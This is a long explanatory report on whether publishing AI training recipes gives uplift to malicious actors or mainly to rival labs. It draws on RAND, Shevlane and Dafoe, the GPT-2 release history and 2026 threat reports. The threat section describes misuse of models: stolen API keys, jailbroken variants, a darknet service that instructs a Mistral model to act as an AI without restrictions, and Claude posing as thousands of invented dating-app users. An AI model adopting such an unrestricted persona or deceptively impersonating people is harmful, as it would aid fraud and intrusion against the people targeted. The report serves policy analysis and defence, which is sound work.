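# Does publishing AI training methods help malicious actors, or mainly well-resourced rival labs?

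## What is a training method, and who might be helped by publishing one?

A training method, or recipe, is the know-how for producing an artificial intelligence (AI) model: the model's design, the choice of data, the training algorithm, its settings and the order of the steps. The developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, publish only part of this know-how. Their two main stated reasons are that competitors could copy a published method and that people who intend harm could use it. Critics of the misuse argument reply that criminals, terrorists and most hostile groups use existing models and could not pay for a frontier training run, so secrecy mainly holds back other large AI companies.

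That reply may be right about some parts of a method and wrong about others, because some parts take far more resources to use than others. Someone with one rented machine has no use for a better way to run a months-long computation on a hundred thousand chips, but might benefit from a better way to adjust a finished model.

### How developers make a large model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The weights start out random, so the first predictions are useless, and training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions.

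Pretraining comes first. The developer chooses an architecture (the arrangement of the function's parts) and assembles a very large body of text, mostly from the internet. Staff remove duplicates and junk and decide how much of each kind of text to keep; the result is called the data mixture. The model then predicts the next token across billions or trillions of examples, and after each batch an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the prediction error. A frontier pretraining run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

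Post-training covers everything the developer does to the weights after pretraining. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, its attempts are scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Post-training usually takes less computing power but more human labour than pretraining.

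Running a model after its weights are fixed is called inference. Developers can still improve performance at this stage by letting the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, or by connecting it to software that lets it search the web and call other programs.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed recent account of what there is to disclose at each stage. It defines an "algorithmic insight" as any novel technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, and it sorts these insights into three categories. Training-time insights include architectures such as the transformer, which most leading language models use, along with optimisers, number formats that save memory, and new ways of cleaning or curating data at scale. They also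 include scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Post-training insights include RLHF and the cheaper kinds of fine-tuning, in which the developer trains only a small set of added weights. Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or better at its tasks, for example by storing the weights at lower precision or prompting the model differently.

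These categories overlap, since RAND lists distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one) as an example of both training-time and inference insights. Inference know-how is not strictly part of a training method, because it produces no new weights, but it matters here because anyone who already has a model can try it.

### Method, code, data and weights

Arguments about "openness" in AI often run together four things that a developer can release separately.

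A training method is a description of how to train a model. It may be very short. Participants in RAND's expert workshop said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. It may also be long, like a complete training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines of code to implement. The code is the method in a form a computer can run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count both ideas and implementations as insights, but the difference matters for publication because a paper can describe a technique and leave the reader to build and debug it, which takes engineers that small groups tend to lack.

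The data are the texts themselves. A developer can describe its data mixture without releasing any of the documents. RAND's definition likewise excludes raw datasets but includes methods of curating them.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the finished product of training, anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training method. With API access, the model instead stays on the developer's servers, and customers send it requests that the developer can monitor and refuse.

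Most of the dispute depends on RAND's distinction between weights and methods. Someone who obtains a frontier model's weights can run or fine-tune it immediately, with no research of their own. Someone who obtains a method gets better at building models, and can apply it to successive generations and adapt it to their own equipment. RAND gives RLHF as an example. Anyone who acquired the technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but they could have made every language model they were able to train much more usable, and the advantage would have compounded.

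Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. A method that cuts computation by a third is worth a great deal to a company that spends heavily on chips, but it saves nothing for someone who never trains a large model.

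Access to one of the four things can also reveal another. Weights can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, and outsiders can work out certain methods by observing a product. RAND's example is the idea of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. A developer's method may therefore become known even if it publishes no paper.

### Who could use a published method

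The useful measure is uplift, which is what a piece of information lets an actor do that it could not otherwise have done, or not as soon or as cheaply. Uplift depends on what the actor already has. RAND's scale of potential thieves of AI secrets, taken from an earlier RAND study of model weights, gives a rough idea of how widely actors differ.

| Actors | People and time | Budget for one operation |
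|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Individual professional hackers | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Major criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
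| The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

These sums are budgets for stealing something, not direct estimates of what the same actors would spend on training a model. The largest is a million times the smallest, though the term "bad actors" would cover everyone in the table. Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and only the budget in the bottom row comes close to that.

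The table has no row for rival labs, meaning other developers with enough computing power and staff to train their own large models. Most of them intend no harm. But malicious actors and rival labs overlap, because a state can be both malicious and well resourced. A government that wants AI for cyberattacks or repression may own large data centres, employ good researchers, or pressure a domestic company that has both. So an argument that holds for a gang of fraudsters can fail for such a state.

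RAND wrote about theft, but publication gives every actor in the table the method without the need to steal it, so they differ only in their ability to use it. Declining to publish keeps a method only from actors who could not have stolen it or discovered it themselves. RAND judged that a developer would need isolated facilities, government-grade vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel to have a plausible claim to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Not publishing a paper therefore probably does least against the malicious actors best equipped to exploit one. Publication would make the largest difference to actors able to apply published knowledge but not to discover it, a band that the researchers Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe named the "Goldilocks zone".

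### What developers have said about withholding

The best-known statement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", the company withheld further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It did disclose that GPT-4 was a transformer-style model, pretrained on data that included public and licensed material and then fine-tuned with RLHF.

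The report's treatment of scaling is a good example of partial disclosure. OpenAI explained that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss (its prediction error at the end of training) from much smaller models, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It printed the form of the equation,

$$L(C) = aC^b + c,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $C$ the computing power, $c$ the part of the loss that no amount of computing removes, and $a$ and $b$ constants fitted to the small runs. It did not print the fitted constants, and it drew the accompanying graph with GPT-4's own computing power set to 1. A reader learns that prediction of this kind works, which is valuable to anyone planning a very large run, and learns almost nothing about how to repeat this one.

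OpenAI did not rank its two reasons in the report, but Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist at the time, did so in an interview with The Verge that week. He said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", according to *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open*, in Fortune (Mollman, 2023). He expected that to change as models grew more capable and became easy to use for great harm. His argument about harm supports guarding weights, because it concerns what people could do with the models. It needs a further step before it applies to a description of how the models were made. Mollman also raised a possible motive unrelated to misuse or engineering rivalry, which is that describing training data may expose a developer to copyright claims.

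More recent documents are similarly reserved. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public internet material, public and private datasets and synthetic data, which would fit many other models. The company gave a more specific reason for secrecy that autumn, when it shared internal evidence with METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason concerns rival developers rather than malicious actors, though it could still be a safety concern if Anthropic thinks a faster race is more dangerous.

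A company can withhold a method for purely commercial reasons and still keep it from malicious actors, so we can't judge the effect of secrecy from the company's motive alone.

### The objection, premise by premise

At full strength the objection makes no claim that malicious actors are harmless, or that AI is useless to them. It runs:

1. Malicious actors use models that already exist. They download open weights or obtain API access, and if they want something better they can wait for the next release.
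2. They cannot afford the computing power, data and engineers that frontier training requires.
3. A recipe is worth little to somebody who cannot carry it out, so publishing one gives malicious actors little uplift.
4. Withholding it therefore mainly affects rival labs, which have the chips and the staff and would put the method to use.

A RAND analysis by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues supports the argument. They write that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to an actor with the computing power, data and talent to execute it. But they add that an actor without those resources might sell the method to someone who has them, or use it to close one particular gap in its abilities. They also note that post-training and inference techniques are cheap enough that small teams, or even individuals, could use them to strengthen public base models without paying for a full training run.

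Malicious actors' reliance on existing models is documented, and the section "What AI do malicious actors use now?" gives the evidence. The claim that they couldn't afford to use a published training method seems right for a criminal gang but doubtful for a wealthy state. The section "Could malicious actors afford to use a published training method?" gives cost figures, including for training runs well short of the frontier.

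Of the four claims, the claim that a recipe adds little is the most open to challenge, because it could be true of some ingredients but not others. The report therefore divides it into three questions: "Do architecture and scaling discoveries help small developers or large ones?", "What does publishing the training data mixture give away?" and "Do reinforcement-learning and fine-tuning recipes help people with small budgets?"

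"What do rival labs gain from each other's methods?" covers how much publication helps rival labs. Even a large gain for them would not settle the question, because a rival lab could use a published method to train a better model and release the weights. Malicious actors would then benefit from a method they could never have used themselves. "Can help to a rival lab reach malicious actors through open weights?" discusses this possibility.

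## How can one tell who gains from a published method?

The term "Goldilocks zone" comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), a paper on whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe compare a world in which researchers publish a piece of knowledge with one in which they withhold it. They then list the factors that determine how much difference publication makes to people who want to cause harm and to people who want to prevent it. They consider only deliberate misuse, not accidents, military instability or the ordinary benefits of open science. A finding that a paper is bad for security would therefore not settle whether to publish it.

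### What an attacker gains

Shevlane and Dafoe begin with what they call counterfactual possession, meaning that the attacker would have obtained the knowledge even without the publication. Attackers with enough expertise and resources might discover it independently. They might also get it from other attackers, or read it in a later paper by somebody else. (Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore later papers when they decide whether to publish, which is a disputed step.)

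It matters when others would discover a method independently, as well as whether they would. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" to describe how long an insight gives an advantage before another group finds it, which is only weeks for some techniques and years for others. If an attacker would have found a method in three months anyway, publishing it gives them a three-month head start.

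The other half of the attacker's side is the capacity to absorb and apply the knowledge, which has three parts:

- **Receptiveness.** Attackers have to notice the research and understand it, which depends on their own ability and on how much the researchers explain.
- **Sufficiency.** Some papers contain everything an attacker needs. Others are useless without a large investment and a good deal of further knowledge.
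- **Transferability.** Work meant for defence can sometimes serve attack. When OpenAI released a detector for machine-written text in 2019, it conceded that adversaries could use the detector to make their text harder to catch.

Training methods for large models score low on sufficiency because, according to RAND, the holder also needs computing power, data and engineers. Publication removes the market that RAND foresaw for stolen recipes, since anyone can read the method for free. But a capable group can still sell what it makes with the method, such as a trained model or a tool that handles the difficult steps for its users. An assessment of sharing among attackers therefore has to cover products as well as ideas. Testing only whether each actor could apply the method alone will miss some of the people it eventually helps.

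### What a defender gains

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. Publication can alert them to a threat, though Shevlane and Dafoe note that a warning is redundant when the way to misuse a technology is already obvious. The benefit also depends on how many more people would start working on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how much it would cost to spread. A website's owner can correct its code in one place, but fully fixing a flaw in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003 required replacing the locks building by building.

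Their starkest example is uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker. Similarly, a general pretraining method does not itself help a bank recognise a fraudulent call. A company that trains large models could use the method to build the bank a better detector, so the defensive benefit is real but indirect, and it too depends on having the resources to train.

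### The Goldilocks zone

Actors of middling capability gain the most from a published method. Weak actors gain little because they cannot apply the knowledge, and the strongest gain little because they would have found it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle range the Goldilocks zone, and they describe two cases in which it widens.

In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge, so even very capable actors gain from its publication. In the "script kiddie" case, named after the slang for an unskilled hacker who runs other people's programs, applying the knowledge takes almost no ability, so the weakest actors gain too.

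One AI publication may contain several kinds of knowledge, each most useful to different actors. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a strong scientific insight matters most to highly capable actors who could not quite have reached it themselves. Code matters more to less capable actors, because highly capable ones can write their own from the paper. Weights matter most to actors who cannot pay for training. On this account, a developer that publishes its method but keeps its code and weights private mainly helps people who are already good at building models, as critics of the misuse argument maintain. But Shevlane and Dafoe add that a paper without code often prompts others to write the tools that weaker actors need.

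### A worked example

Suppose a lab publishes a change to the optimiser that cuts the computing cost of any pretraining run by 30 per cent. The figures below are illustrative assumptions. The last column multiplies the saving by the chance that the actor would not soon have had the method anyway.

| Actor | Spending on one pretraining run | Saving from the method | Chance of soon having it anyway | Expected saving |
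|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | $100 | $30 | About 0% | At most $30 |
| Criminal group | $100,000 | $30,000 | About 0% | At most $30,000 |
| Mid-sized lab | $20 million | $6 million | 20% | $4.8 million |
| Frontier lab | $500 million | $150 million | 90% | $15 million |

The sums for the individual and the criminal group are maximums because either may lack the skill to implement the change. Even if the criminals manage it, they save $30,000 on a model that is probably worse than one they could download for free. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the attacker would have had the knowledge anyway. Where good open-weight models exist, it matters more whether the attacker would have had the capability without the method, since someone who has never heard of the method can get that capability from a free download.

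The mid-sized lab is in the Goldilocks zone. It can implement the change, would probably not have found it soon, and saves about a quarter of its budget. The frontier lab probably already has the trick or an equivalent, and its expected saving is only 3 per cent of its budget, but in dollars it gains three times as much as the mid-sized lab. So the actors in the zone are those whose abilities change most, but they don't necessarily gain the most money. A hostile state with a large computing programme would belong in one of the two bottom rows, whatever its intentions.

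The result would be different for a technique that improves trained models with little compute, because the individual and the criminal group could apply it to weights they had already downloaded.

### GPT-2 as a test

In February 2019 OpenAI published much of the method behind GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights trained on 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned of misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. The company released a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the larger model's weights. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but expected the restriction to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the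 consequences.

Academic researchers in language processing mostly reacted badly to OpenAI withholding the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

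By then a full-sized copy was public. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained it without any previous experience of language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. The students adapted the published code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington, and hardly changed its training settings. The dataset was harder to reconstruct, because OpenAI had disclosed that it collected pages linked from well-rated Reddit posts but had explained little about how it cleaned them. The students started from a public archive of Reddit posts, removed duplicates and non-English pages, and chose their own filters. Their model's prediction errors were similar to GPT-2's on most of the test sets.

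The students are a nearly ideal example of people who gain from a published method. They probably would not have invented GPT-2, but they could build it once they had OpenAI's paper, another group's code and free use of Google's chips. They concluded that "an overwhelming number of interested parties could replicate GPT-2". Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that people with similar support could replicate it. A fraud ring has no university behind it and is unlikely to receive a computing grant.

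The students released their reconstruction of the withheld dataset as OpenWebText, and by early 2023 it was the most downloaded of 20,000 datasets on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023). Gokaslan attributed its popularity to OpenAI's refusal to release the original. In this case, withholding the dataset led outsiders to make a public substitute that many more people used.

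OpenAI also looked for misuse of GPT-2. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues divided malicious actors into low-skilled people with few resources, moderately skilled programmers, and well-resourced groups such as state-sponsored hackers. The researchers monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing misuse, but these people showed little understanding of machine learning, and there was no sign that anyone was writing code to misuse the model. The discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers concluded that the threat from less capable actors was not as immediate as they had thought. They could say much less about states and sophisticated criminals, who do not plan on public forums, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

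The model could be used to cause harm. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, working with OpenAI, fine-tuned it on four sets of extremist writing, and it produced text consistent with each ideology.

This record is consistent with the objection to secrecy, since low-skilled actors had the paper for months and did nothing visible with it. However, OpenAI also saw no strong evidence that anyone misused the available weights, including the students' full-sized copy. The case therefore does not show whether low-skilled actors were unable to use the method or simply had no use for the model.

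OpenAI could observe misuse more easily after 2020, when it offered GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, through an API that it could monitor. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing the model. They had used it for far more than the political disinformation OpenAI had prepared for, including spam for dubious medical products. GPT-3 was a better model and users didn't have to train it, so some of the abuse came from people who would presumably never have trained a model themselves.

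### What GPT-2 cannot tell us about frontier models

A frontier run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is thousands of times as expensive as the students' copy. An ordinary research grant would not cover it, and settings borrowed from a similar model would not be enough to keep a hundred thousand chips working together for months. So the ease of copying GPT-2 is poor evidence that a published frontier method would spread to students, let alone to criminals.

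The lack of visible misuse is not very reassuring either. GPT-2 wrote plausible paragraphs but often lost the thread, so its record is weak evidence about models that can write working software. Looking back on the decision, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI at the time, wrote that well-founded forecasts of AI risk do come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely (quoted by the software developer Simon Willison in *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). Nine months without visible misuse are consistent with his view.

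The barrier also falls with time. Willison (2026) reproduces an estimate that training a model of GPT-2's quality cost about $43,000 in 2019 and about $73 in January 2026. Better chips account for some of the fall and better methods for some of it. What such a model could do for a malicious actor is now negligible beside what free models offer, so the price matters less than the trend. ("Could malicious actors afford to use a published training method?" deals with present costs.)

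Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess a line of research rather than a single paper. One objection to OpenAI's caution about releasing GPT-2 in 2019 was that nobody could control the model's text well enough to automate a disinformation campaign. Two other models, Grover and Salesforce's CTRL, soon reduced that weakness by letting users specify details such as an article's title.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

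Researchers often defend publication by saying that another group would soon release the same result, or that theirs adds only a little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should set both arguments aside and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They worry that if every lab justifies publishing by pointing to the others, all of them will publish, even if each would have preferred that nobody did.

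OpenAI took the opposite view in practice. When it released the second-smallest GPT-2 model in May 2019, it said one factor it had considered was how likely others were to replicate and publish the results, and how soon. By November, Solaiman and colleagues thought secrecy no longer worked, because motivated actors could replicate the results whatever OpenAI did.

The replications give some support to each side. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he would release a full-sized copy on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to. He changed his mind after talking to other researchers, so a norm of restraint can influence people who have no obligation to the original developer. The Brown students published their replication anyway. For this reason, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's later dissertation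 based on 42 interviews, treats staged release as dependent on coordination between researchers.

Coordination to keep a method private is less likely to succeed when more labs hold the method. If each lab independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it private, the chance that none of them publishes is 81 per cent with two labs and about 35 per cent ($0.9^{10}$) with ten.

Shevlane and Dafoe's rule is reasonable for choosing a norm, but it gives the wrong answer for predicting the effect of a single publication. If a rival will release the same method next month, publishing it this month gives it to malicious actors only one month sooner. Similarly, American companies making an agreement can reasonably ignore what they would otherwise have published themselves, but they have to account for labs elsewhere that never signed it.

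### Are AI methods like software flaws?

Much of the argument for openness in 2019 came from computer security, where researchers usually tell the vendor about a flaw and later publish it. Grover's developers argued that defenders needed to study such models and that malicious actors could easily build them on their own. Salesforce's chief scientist, Richard Socher, made a similar case for releasing CTRL. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe in an interview that software researchers often delay disclosure by only about a month, far less than OpenAI did.

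Shevlane and Dafoe think the analogy with software flaws is misleading. A software vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. AI more often exploits ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Nobody can patch that habit, and detecting fake voices might require monitoring everybody's calls. People can also use a detector to select fakes that are harder to catch. When Grover's developers discarded the articles their detector recognised, the detector did worse on the rest until they trained it on many new examples.

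Shevlane and Dafoe's reasoning is persuasive for voice imitation and mass-produced text. It applies less well to training methods, which can be used against many targets. Somebody could use a more efficiently trained model for telephone fraud, which can't be patched, or to look for software flaws, which the vendor can also search for and fix. They call their analysis preliminary and claim only that publication would be bad for security in "a significant fraction of cases".

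Another of their points applies more directly to frontier methods. Many defenders are large technology companies whose AI researchers are better placed than most attackers to discover a method independently. These companies are at the far right of the hump and need publication least.

GPT-2 also provides some evidence about what defenders need. Solaiman and colleagues trained a detector on samples of GPT-2's output. They built it on RoBERTa, a Facebook model that does not generate text, and it recognised the full GPT-2 model's output about 95 per cent of the time. It did better than a detector built on a GPT-2 of equivalent capacity, whereas Grover's developers had reported that the best detector of a model's text was the model itself, which was an argument for releasing the model. OpenAI had released about 250,000 samples for each model and sampling setting in May, six months before the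 largest weights, so outsiders could work on detection without the weights or the training code.

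## What AI do malicious actors use now?

The objection's first premise is that malicious actors use existing models. Whether this is true depends on how many of them adjust downloaded weights or train a model from scratch.

Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI or security services. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigates hacking and propaganda campaigns, published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) in February, followed by editions in May, September and November. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable cases among users of its Claude models. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses records that Talos, Cisco's security research arm, collected from attackers' own computers. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) and Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence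 Report* (2026) describe what those two security companies found by monitoring what criminals write to one another.

| Collector | Period | Material | AI that the actors used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February | October to December 2025 | Misuse of Google's Gemini models, malware, underground forums | Commercial services, some through stolen access |
| Google, September | About May to September 2026 | Break-ins that Google's Mandiant unit investigated, tracking of known groups, attacks on Google's platforms | Coding assistants and AI agents, some through stolen access |
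| Google, November | Up to November 2026 | Misuse of Gemini and other companies' tools | Groups of AI agents |
| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | Activity on Anthropic's own service | Claude, through ordinary accounts, resellers and stolen access; a few privately run models |
| Biasini | Up to August 2026 | Prompt logs from attackers' computers | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini |
| Check Point Research | January and February 2026 | Criminal forums | Mostly commercial services, some downloaded models |
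| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | Criminal forums and chat channels | Modified or "trained" models on private machines, and commercial services |

### Paid accounts and stolen keys

In late 2025, hackers working for North Korea, Iran, China and Russia used Gemini to research targets, write deceptive messages and fix their code. Google concluded that malicious actors "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on mature commercial ones.

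Attacks became faster during 2026, but attackers still used models that were already trained. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports from Google's September findings that a criminal used several AI agents to build and launch a large password-stealing operation in less than six hours. In a break-in in spring 2026, an attacker used a coding chatbot with a prompt and ready-made instructions for agents. By November, Google was reporting that more attackers had moved from simple prompting to multi-agent frameworks, which are programs that divide a job among several running copies of a model. Writing such a framework takes programming skill but doesn't involve changing the model's weights.

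Some of the actors Anthropic describes have government backing. One group, whose methods match those of the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used Claude in operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A local Chinese state security bureau wrote its staff a manual on using AI for surveillance. Three Iranian propaganda institutions planned campaigns with Claude even though Anthropic blocks access from Iran. China has several of the world's leading AI developers, so its security services have domestic models to choose from, but some of their staff and contractors used an American one. The first premise therefore holds for at least some actors for whom the second premise, that they cannot afford to train their own models, is doubtful.

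Many of the others did not pay for their access. Programs connect to a hosted model with an API key, a password that bills each request to a customer's account, and criminals now steal and resell these keys. A lone French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that attackers also steal cloud computing. They could in principle use it to train a model, so an actor's own budget is an imperfect guide to what it could train.

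A Russian-speaking criminal group sought to steal access to an unreleased Anthropic model rather than wait for the next release or build a model itself. It tried more than a dozen routes and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but it never got in.

Malicious actors also combined AI services when one could not do everything they needed. A China-based company ran more than 20 dating apps, where it used Claude to pose as over 4,700 invented people and talk to at least 25,000 real users in two weeks. Claude does not produce images, so the company used another developer's model to make the profile pictures. It also used a third, smaller model to suggest replies for its human workers.

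Talos's records help check the AI developers' reports, because they come from the attackers' side and cover several companies' products. Biasini found people using these tools to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and search for security flaws. The results depended heavily on skill: novices produced programs that worked but did little and that they could not improve, while experts built complex tools. Check Point Research describes an extreme case of expert use, in which one developer with deep security knowledge wrote a malware framework called VoidLink with a paid coding assistant from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The plan had allowed 30 weeks for three teams, but the developer had more than 88,000 lines of working code in under a week, without needing to know anything about training a model.

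### Services sold as custom models

Some sellers on criminal forums claim to have built their own models. The best-known recent example, Xanthorox, was advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" for writing malware and running phishing campaigns. Google investigated and found that it was a wrapper, a product that passes customers' requests to someone else's model. Its operators had used free open-source software to combine several commercial AI services, including Gemini. Google then shut down the accounts and projects it could link to Xanthorox, which would not have disabled a self-hosted model.

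After the source code of a similar service leaked, the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University in St Petersburg analysed it. The newspaper Kommersant reported their findings in *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* ("Ordinary neural networks sold on the darknet as 'hacker AI' for $60–700", 2026). The service used an open-weight model from the French company Mistral to compose answers from public articles on cybersecurity. The model had a standing instruction to act as an AI without restrictions. The service was advertised as having automatic network scanning and viruses that rewrite themselves, but neither feature existed.

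More than 4,000 people had registered, and about 200 had paid. If each paying customer had paid once, at the highest price the researchers found for such services, the operators would have taken in about $140,000. The total could have been higher if customers renewed, or lower if they paid less. The operators had little reason to train a model, since customers were already paying for access to a free one with a paragraph of instructions added.

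In a third deception that Anthropic found, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their Claude logins.

These three exposed services may not represent the market, because a seller with a real custom model and a few trusted customers would be harder to expose. But the evidence about them is unusually direct. Google could see the accounts behind Xanthorox, and the Russian researchers had the code. Someone relying on advertisements would have wrongly counted Xanthorox and the Mistral service as custom criminal models.

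### How many cases involved training?

Anthropic's report is the best basis for a count. Excluding distillation, it describes 37 cases: six of hacking and related crime, nine of influence campaigns, ten in its section on surveillance, six of weapons development or procurement, five of biological research and one of romance fraud.

Only one of them clearly involved training. A small team of Russian freelancers writing software for a swarm of attack drones rented a machine with graphics chips and used it to train an image classifier on footage of combat in Ukraine. The classifier sorted what appeared on a drone's camera into "enemy" and "friendly", a task for which no company sells a ready-made model. Anthropic judged that the team was not part of the Russian state but had ties to a regional university.

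This team did benefit from published methods. For well over a decade, researchers have openly described how to train image classifiers, and training one takes a tiny fraction of the computing power that a large language model needs. But nothing that a frontier developer could now withhold would have stopped the team. The case suggests that small, skilled groups will train a model when the task is narrow, the model is small and no product on the market meets their needs.

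In three other cases, the actor may have trained or adapted a small model, or may have used a finished one. A commercial surveillance vendor had a classifier for social media posts and a collection of artificial training data. A state-supported researcher built a "generative pipeline" for designing compounds based on animal venoms. An Iranian propagandist cloned the voices of three writers. Counting all three would bring the total to four cases out of 37, and Anthropic does not describe any of the four as training a large language model from scratch. The organisations it accuses of training language models with Claude's help are seven Chinese AI companies, all of them through distillation, which the section "What do rival labs gain from each other's methods?" covers.

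Google's reports don't allow a similar count. In February, Google attributed the distillation attempts it had seen to companies and researchers, and none to the government hacking groups it tracks. One finding from May could involve training. Scoop's *Google Threat Report Warns AI-Driven Cyber Operations Are Scaling* mentions Chinese and North Korean actors using specialised datasets of software flaws. They could have trained a model on these datasets or given them to an existing model as reference material. The second use is more likely, because Scoop mentions the datasets together with "expert-style prompting".

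The Russian researchers also reviewed 55 documented cases of AI in cyberattacks. According to Kommersant's summary, attackers used AI for reconnaissance, malicious code, sorting stolen data and extortion, all of which an already trained model can do. The models acted autonomously or nearly so in five cases, which included attacks, tests that went wrong and legal searches for flaws.

### Do criminals run models of their own?

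Flashpoint, by contrast, analyzed more than 22 million posts about AI and crime from the first half of 2026 and concluded that criminals could now run "customized, illicitly-trained models or jailbroken variants" on their own machines. It also reported that they were developing "bespoke, malicious LLMs" (large language models). If many criminals are training their own models, the first premise is wrong, and published methods may be helping them.

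Flashpoint's two main claims could both be true even if no criminals had trained a model. The first is that criminals run trained models *or* existing ones without their restrictions, and the second is that they develop their own models *or* find ways around the limits on commercial ones. Flashpoint does not name any trained models, say how many it found or define "trained".

People use the word "trained" for very different things. A seller may say that a model is "trained for hacking" after writing instructions for it, or after connecting it to a folder of articles, as the operators of the Mistral service did. Neither changes the model's weights. Someone else may fine-tune a downloaded model and pass it on to hundreds of people, who only have to download it. Training a model from scratch is a much larger undertaking, and the only one of these that a frontier developer's pretraining recipe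 would help with. Fine-tuning requires some published technique, but cheap ones have been public for years (see "Do reinforcement-learning and fine-tuning recipes help people with small budgets?").

Check Point studied the same kind of material at the start of the same period and found far less. Forum members of all skill levels were trying out downloaded models, mainly for privacy and to avoid bans, but were disappointed with the results. They talked about fine-tuning more than they did it, and Check Point calls it "aspirational". They estimated that a good private model would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to twelve months to train, and they admitted that such models made a lot up. One seller of hacking tools called running a model locally "more of a burden than something productive". Check Point concluded that "the cyber crime ecosystem is not developing its own AI capability".

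These complaints may already be out of date. Both downloaded models that Check Point names date from 2023, and much better ones were available by early 2026. The Russian researchers estimate that open-weight models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months. Forum members could therefore have made large gains in the months after Check Point's study just by downloading newer models. That would explain the move to private machines that Flashpoint describes, even if no forum members did any training themselves.

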